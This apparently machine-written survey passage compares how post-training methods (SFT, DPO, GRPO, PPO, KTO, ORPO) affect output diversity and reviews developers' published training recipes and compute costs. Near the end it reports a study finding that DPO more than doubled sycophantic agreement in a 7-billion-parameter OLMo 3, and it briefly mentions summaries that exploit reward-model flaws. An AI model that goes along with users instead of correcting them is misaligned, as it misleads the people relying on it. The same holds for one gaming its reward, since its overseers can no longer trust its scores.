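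After SFT on news, semantic diversity hardly differed between methods. The three direct methods matched the SFT model to two decimal places, which fits the earlier suspicion that these runs barely trained. GRPO did change the model, raising the news win rate from 54.9% to 63.1%, but semantic diversity stayed at about 0.3, so a higher win rate doesn't have to reduce diversity. Mixed SFT followed by DPO gave the best win rate without pseudo-labels, 68.5%, but its semantic diversity was 0.21, compared with GRPO's 0.31.

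Averaging over 500 articles makes each model's score fairly precise, but each method was again run only once, and another run might score differently.

### "The article discusses"

Karouzos and colleagues also looked for mode collapse across articles by comparing summaries of three pieces, about food trends, the Greek island of Kefalonia and video technology in football. The DPO model trained on Reddit gave each summary a different tone. The DPO model trained on pseudo-labels opened all three with "The article discusses" and continued with phrases such as "The author describes" and "The article recommends".

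By exact matching, this template appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries. The model had copied it from its teacher, which used it in 10.5% of summaries. The rate was only about 0.2% in human-written summaries and in those from models trained on Reddit. The judge doesn't penalise the repetition because it scores one summary at a time, and each one reads well.

Semantic diversity measures how alike sixteen summaries of the *same* article are, so a template that appears in one summary out of ten can't explain a score of 0.07. The way the researchers sampled from the teacher may explain more of it. They used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the teacher would open a summary one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time. At 0.7, the second opening's share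 falls to about 4%, and the 90% cutoff then removes it. The student is never trained on the second opening, so it will rarely write it even at a temperature of 1.

If this is the main cause, the team could keep its pseudo-labels and sample the teacher more freely, or use several teachers. The study didn't test either change. It also didn't measure the diversity of the teacher's outputs. That measurement would show how much of the narrowing the student added.

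### Metric, temperature and length

Other studies rank the methods differently. Janiak and colleagues measured diversity for the LLaMA models they had trained on instructions and safety data. The table shows their results on following AlpacaEval instructions and summarising Reddit posts, both of which were unfamiliar to these models.

| Method | AlpacaEval, semantic, temperature 0.1 | AlpacaEval, semantic, temperature 1 | AlpacaEval, EAD, temperature 1 | Reddit, semantic, temperature 1 |
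|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.764 | 0.370 |
| PPO | 0.089 | 0.302 | 0.769 | 0.340 |
| DPO | 0.090 | 0.261 | 0.782 | 0.362 |
| KTO | 0.080 | 0.195 | 0.805 | 0.346 |
| ORPO | 0.104 | 0.308 | 0.811 | 0.375 |

Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced semantic diversity compared with SFT, but in their own figures PPO scored above SFT on AlpacaEval and on the familiar instructions, and below it on the other two datasets. On Reddit posts, PPO's score was only 8% lower than SFT's. In the five-method study, PPO trained on Reddit data scored less than half as high as SFT on news.

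The strength of the KL penalty may explain part of this contrast. Janiak and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.4, eight times the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, and tuned it to keep the divergence below 6. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the two values of $\beta$ aren't strictly comparable.

Temperature had a larger effect than the choice of method. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased semantic diversity by at least 0.115 for every method on every dataset, while the largest gap between two methods at a temperature of 1 was 0.113. At 0.1, most differences between methods on AlpacaEval almost disappeared. Two studies that sample at different temperatures can therefore report different diversity scores even if their models are equally diverse.

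The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On AlpacaEval, KTO had the lowest semantic diversity but the second-highest EAD, so its answers varied in wording but made much the same points. SFT had the lowest EAD, so by that metric alone, preference training appears to increase variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

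Length complicates both measures. Suppose the sixteen summaries of an article together use 300 different words. The share of different words is 0.54 (300 out of 560) if each summary has 35 words, but 0.19 (300 out of 1,600) if each has 100. The Reddit-trained and pseudo-labelled summaries of the Kefalonia article had these lengths, so some of the fall in EAD from 0.86 to 0.51 may reflect longer summaries. Longer summaries also cover more of the article, which probably brings their embeddings closer together. A fairer comparison would cut all summaries to the same length or ask every model for the same number of words.

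Kirk and colleagues had a similar problem with instruction following, where initial tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity between PPO and SFT. They suspect the metrics work better on single sentences than on long answers, and note that PPO's longer outputs can distort the comparison. Their evidence that PPO makes a model's output less diverse therefore comes from summarisation.

Whether ORPO's output is more diverse than DPO's also depends on the study. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2 and Llama 2 with both methods, sampled eight responses to each instruction and compared them using embeddings from Google's Gemini Pro. For both models, ORPO's responses to a single instruction were more alike than DPO's. Janiak and colleagues found ORPO more diverse than DPO on all four of their datasets, and in the five-method study ORPO was at least as diverse as DPO in every column.

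For Phi-2, however, ORPO's responses to different instructions varied more than DPO's. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO fits its responses more closely to each instruction. Low diversity per prompt combined with high diversity across prompts suits factual questions, where the answer should change with the question but not when a user asks the same question again. Ranking methods by per-prompt diversity alone would count that consistency against ORPO.

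### One attempt or many

When a program can check answers, evaluators can measure whether variety is useful. They give the model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. From $n$ attempts, of which $c$ are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

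With four attempts and one correct answer, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model almost always solves both, while the second stays at 50% because it repeats the same success and the same failure.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured this trade-off on mathematical proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They gave each model 256 attempts at each of 200 new problems. Their version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. The last column gives the entropy of the models' choices of lemmas, a measure of how varied those choices were.

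| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 by almost 15 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.5 points, so with 256 attempts per problem it solved 11 fewer problems than the starting model. The starting model had already overtaken it by sixteen attempts. An entropy of 4.14 corresponds to an even choice among about 63 lemmas, and an entropy of 2.60 to an even choice among about 13. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof sixteen times.

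With the KL penalty, the model kept its ability to solve rare problems, but GRPO's gain on the first attempt was 9.3 points smaller. The small differences in the third column mean little, because α-DPG's lead over GRPO with the penalty is only three of the 200 problems.

Kruszewski and colleagues' α-DPG method trains the model towards an explicit target, which is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the right ones kept. If the starting model gives the only two correct proofs probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the target gives them 0.83 and 0.17. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how training measures the distance to this target. Values near 0 approach forward KL, which heavily penalises leaving out a correct proof, and values near 1 approach reverse KL, which heavily penalises writing a wrong one.

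Kruszewski and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on reverse KL, which ordinary policy-gradient training minimises implicitly. This is compatible with the earlier argument that reverse KL alone doesn't make the optimum narrow, because they attribute the problem to training a limited network towards a target that is itself varied. They leave open whether the cause is the path that training takes or the best policy the network can represent. Neither explanation is needed for the loss of diversity in GRPO without a penalty. Once every response is correct, the reward is the same whether the model writes one proof or fifty different ones, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety.

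No program can check news summaries in this way, but a reward model can choose the best of several samples. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, best-of-16 sampling beat PPO on news. This method depends on the sixteen summaries being different, and samples with a semantic diversity of 0.07 would be near-copies.

### Ways to restore variety

The easiest way to increase output diversity is to raise the sampling temperature. On Sequential Instructions, Janiak and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1 didn't lower any method's factuality score, although KTO's conciseness score fell by 6.1 points. They cite other work in which accuracy dropped substantially only at temperatures above 1. This limits how much a higher temperature can help a model whose outputs still vary little at 1. If such a model gives one opening a probability of 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the second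 to only about 4%, and it raises the probability of bad tokens in the same way.

A stronger KL penalty helped diversity in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments but not in Kirk and colleagues', where increasing $\beta$ lowered both the win rate and per-prompt diversity. In theory, a larger $\beta$ moves the optimum back towards the more varied SFT model, so Kirk and colleagues' result probably reflects how PPO training went rather than the objective. Kruszewski and colleagues also had an easier comparison, between a penalty and none. A team can't assume that increasing $\beta$ will help diversity and would need to measure it at each setting.

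Rewarding rare successes looks more efficient. In the Lean experiments, the bonus for unlikely proofs recovered 5 of the 5.5 points that GRPO had lost at 256 attempts, and lowered the first-attempt result by only 2.3 points. The bonus is safe here because any proof that passes the checker is valid, however unusual it is.

Diversity-aware losses apply the same idea to preferences. Karouzos and colleagues point to Diverse Preference Optimization (2025), which changes how responses are paired. It uses a rare good response as the preferred one and a common poor response as the rejected one, so the loss favours both quality and rarity. For news summaries, this would require a reward model to score the responses. A high-scoring summary may be rare because it is unusually good or because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, and a reward model trained on Reddit would be more prone to such errors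 on news.

Verbalized sampling leaves the model unchanged. The user asks for several responses in one prompt, each with an estimate of its probability, so that the model writes out alternatives instead of repeating its most likely response. This suits story ideas or jokes, but a summarising service that shows each reader one summary would pay for the extra text and then discard most of it.

Changing the training data had a larger measured effect on summaries than any of these. In the five-method study, replacing the teacher's summaries in SFT with a mixture of human-written ones raised semantic diversity from 0.07 to 0.31 but lowered win rate by 26 points. Karouzos and colleagues propose mixing human-written and synthetic data as future work. A tenth of the synthetic data gave almost the full win rate, so there seems to be room to add human-written data.

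### When less variety is acceptable

Lost diversity matters for uses in which a repeated response is wasted, such as writing stories, generating attacks to test another model, and any procedure that samples many responses and filters them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable to PPO for these three.

Karouzos and colleagues regard low logical diversity as desirable in summaries, which need less variety of content. SFT on the teacher's summaries scored 0.88 on this measure, and SFT on the dataset's own news summaries scored 1.10. The researchers take the lower score as a sign of consistent factual retrieval, but sixteen summaries can also agree on the same mistake, so checking their accuracy requires comparing them with the article.

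Readers of the news service in the running example would see only one of the sixteen summaries generated for each article, so they would notice if summaries of different articles kept opening the same way, but not if the sixteen summaries of one article were nearly identical. Diversity across prompts is therefore the more important measure for this team. Karouzos and colleagues counted how often one template appeared across articles, but their scores for the five methods cover only repeated summaries of the same article.

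## What the published recipes of model developers show

A developer's account of how it trained a released model shows that a recipe works at full scale, but seldom that another recipe would have done worse, because few teams can afford to train a large model twice. Cost, available data and existing software also influence the choice of recipe. Many leading developers don't disclose their methods, so most of this evidence comes from companies and institutes that release their models' weights.

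That secrecy affected the debate about PPO and DPO. In 2024, the newsletter Interconnects reported off-the-record claims that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but did not name the tests. Its author had just worked on *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added only 1.2 points. The same post described the open software for large-scale reinforcement learning as fragile and disconnected from industry practice. Open groups therefore had a practical reason to prefer DPO, regardless of which method performed better.

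### From DPO to checkable answers

Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 3 (2024) in several rounds of SFT and DPO, using a reward model to select the best sampled responses for SFT. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI added a third stage in Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the recipe as SFT, then DPO on pairs that include the model's own responses, then reinforcement learning with correctness checks as the reward.

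DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made reinforcement learning the main stage. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to GRPO. Training for the released model alternated between SFT and GRPO, and used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in its last stage. Alibaba used a similar sequence for its largest Qwen3 models (2025) and trained the smaller ones on the larger ones' outputs.

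| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO, repeated |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, GRPO, SFT, GRPO |
| Qwen3, largest models (2025) | SFT, GRPO, SFT, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, a GRPO variant |
| Solar Open (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, then distillation |

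All the recipes since Tülu 3 in this table include reinforcement learning, but only some include DPO. KTO and ORPO don't appear at all.

The stages also use one another's outputs. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the SFT data included successful solutions from preliminary reinforcement learning runs.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change, replacing a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, which DeepSeek says often degrades performance, with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO, and then distilled more than ten of them into one model. During distillation, this model generates its own responses, and training reduces the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the relevant specialist. This final stage is online but has no reward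 to maximise, so it belongs to neither the policy-gradient nor the direct preference family.

### The three stages of OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed open recipe. The Allen Institute released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. Of the model's two main versions, Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The table shows the data for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

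| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 2.15 million examples |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts |

Think's DPO pairs came from a method called delta learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, because the method assumes the larger model's is better. Instruct's data added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and some longer conversations.

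The DPO loss in this recipe divides each log-ratio by the response's length and uses $\beta = 5$. This is equivalent to $\beta = 0.1$ in the ordinary DPO loss for a 50-token response, and to $\beta = 0.0005$ for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. Published values of $\beta$ therefore can't be compared without checking which loss they belong to.

For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO without a KL penalty and with most of the changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Programs checked the responses to mathematics and coding problems and to instructions with precise constraints. General chat made up about a fifth of Think's prompts, and another language model scored the responses to these from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer.

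### What each stage contributed

Ettinger and colleagues tested the stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The scores are averages over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

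DPO added 2.6 points, and reinforcement learning then added another 1.4. Reinforcement learning directly after SFT added 1.8 points, although the paper states that it yields greater improvements after DPO. The final model scored higher with DPO because reinforcement learning started from a better model, and the gain from reinforcement learning was about the same either way.

The team evaluated each of these models only once, but its measurements of how much scores vary between repeated evaluations imply a standard error of roughly 0.2 points for such an average. Evaluation noise therefore can't explain the 2.2-point benefit of including DPO. Variation between training runs could explain part of it, but the team didn't measure that here.

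DPO outperformed reinforcement learning alone, but the comparison between the two families was unfair because the DPO pairs contained complete solutions by a stronger model, while reinforcement learning provided only scores for the model's own attempts. The team also didn't try online DPO, KTO, ORPO or PPO at either stage.

A second experiment shows why the team kept DPO. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered a development checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same checkpoint, using the contrast between those responses and the small model's, raised the score to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, but this is hard to reconcile with the score of 83.2 for the model that wrote them.

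This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better on responses like the policy's own. However, OLMo 3 had already learned from the reasoning of QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so the preferred responses may have been somewhat familiar to it.

The choice of pairs mattered as much as the choice of stages. For Instruct, the team first tried to improve its older preference data by having stronger models write the responses. The average score was 55.4, no better than with the old data, probably because both responses in a pair were now good. Adding responses from weak models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4, and combining these pairs with delta learning raised it to 60.4.

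### Gains on some tests, losses on others

Averaging the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model hides differences between them. The team first released the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and later continued training to 2,300 steps.

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
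| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (judged win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in coding, and reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement on IFBench. IFBench uses different constraints from those in training, so the model's skill at following instructions transferred well to unfamiliar ones.

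By contrast, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning erased that gain, even though a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat. The win rate also fell during reinforcement learning for both Instruct models, from 43.3% to 40.9% at 7 billion parameters and from 69.7% to 59.8% at 32 billion. It rose slightly for the smaller Think model.

When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on precise instructions, its instruction-following score rose but its AlpacaEval win rate dropped. Training on the full mixture of tasks achieved a similar instruction-following score and kept the win rate high. DeepSeek reached the opposite conclusion about mixed reinforcement learning, but the two developers' models differ too much in size and purpose to tell who is right.

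DPO also changed behaviour that the benchmarks didn't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user instead of correcting them. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of it than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, although the delta-learning pairs also improved reasoning scores.

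The evidence on diversity is more favourable. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Think model had lower entropy than after SFT, meaning its next-token choices were narrower, but it solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts.

### Why developers combine the families

In an early version of the textbook, Lambert assigns format and basic instruction following to SFT, style and subtle human preferences to preference training, and improving performance where answers can be checked to reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 fits this division well, but OLMo 3 less so, because DPO improved its mathematics and coding in addition to its chat.

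Training with DPO on a stronger model's solutions can also make good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to sample and reward them. OLMo 3's results with many attempts per problem fit this explanation.

Running DPO before reinforcement learning can also help with length. Preferred responses are often longer than rejected ones, which teaches a model to be verbose. For Instruct's chat data, the team kept only pairs that differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, but the model scored higher after reinforcement learning, and training was steadier. The team thinks shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit.

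Reinforcement learning became standard because it worked on tasks with checkable answers, but developers now also use it on tasks that are hard to check. For these, DeepSeek-V4 replaced the usual reward model, which returns a single number, with the policy itself, which judges responses against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. However, because the same model writes and judges, it may miss flaws in its own responses.

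Having checkable problems also doesn't explain which developers use DPO. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute both had checkable mathematics and coding problems, but only the Allen Institute put a DPO stage before reinforcement learning.

The team in the running example could borrow two ideas from OLMo 3. The team's news articles come with human-written summaries, so a language model could score the policy's summaries against them during reinforcement learning. This would avoid the need for a reward model trained on Reddit, although it might also reward the terse style of the reference summaries. The team could also create preference pairs by having a large and a very small model summarise each article. The small model's summary might be a more useful contrast than the human-written one that Karouzos and colleagues used. However, OLMo 3's experiments didn't cover news summaries, and the rise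 in sycophancy is a reason to check for side effects.

### Memory, sampling and accelerator hours

PPO's most obvious drawback was the memory needed for its four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning has no value network, its loss needs no reference policy, and programs replace the reward model in scoring responses to most prompts. The main computational burden is now sampling the responses.

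For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, 64 GPUs updated the policy while another 160 ran 20 copies of it to generate responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In one representative run, a training step took 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125.

The table estimates the cost of each stage from the GPU counts and times that Ettinger and colleagues give.

| Stage, 32-billion-parameter Think | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
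|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one learning rate | 256 | 36 hours | 9,200 |
| DPO, one learning rate | 64 | at most 18 hours | at most 1,200 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 224 | about 5 days | 26,900 |
| Reinforcement learning, extension | 224 | 21 days | 112,900 |

At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, a DPO run cost at most about $2,300, the first reinforcement learning run about $54,000 and the extension about $226,000.

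These figures overstate DPO's advantage because they leave out the computation used to generate the preference pairs. The larger Qwen model generated the 200,000 preferred responses, while the first reinforcement learning run used about 768,000 responses. If the responses were equally long, generating the preferred ones would have taken about a quarter as much sampling as that run. But the team could reuse the pairs for every learning rate it tried, whereas each reinforcement learning run needs new responses.

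This difference also affects the quality of the evidence, because DPO's settings may be closer to their best than those for reinforcement learning. The team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, but found reinforcement learning too expensive to test the full range of datasets and algorithms. It developed the prompt mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one.

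Software can affect the computing time that training needs as much as the algorithm does. One pass through the reinforcement learning data for a 7-billion-parameter model first took 14 days on 72 GPUs, or about 24,200 GPU-hours. After the team rewrote its sampling software, it took 7 days on 40 GPUs, or about 6,700 GPU-hours. The new software starts another response as soon as one finishes, and updates the copies of the model used for sampling while they are still generating responses. A single response can therefore come from several versions of the policy, so the training is only approximately online.

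Smaller projects can run either family of methods. *WildTrace* (2026) reran OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter DPO stage on eight GPUs, half as many as the original team used. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained models with LoRA. An SFT run took about 11 hours on one H100 GPU and a DPO run about 33 hours, while GRPO used four GPUs.
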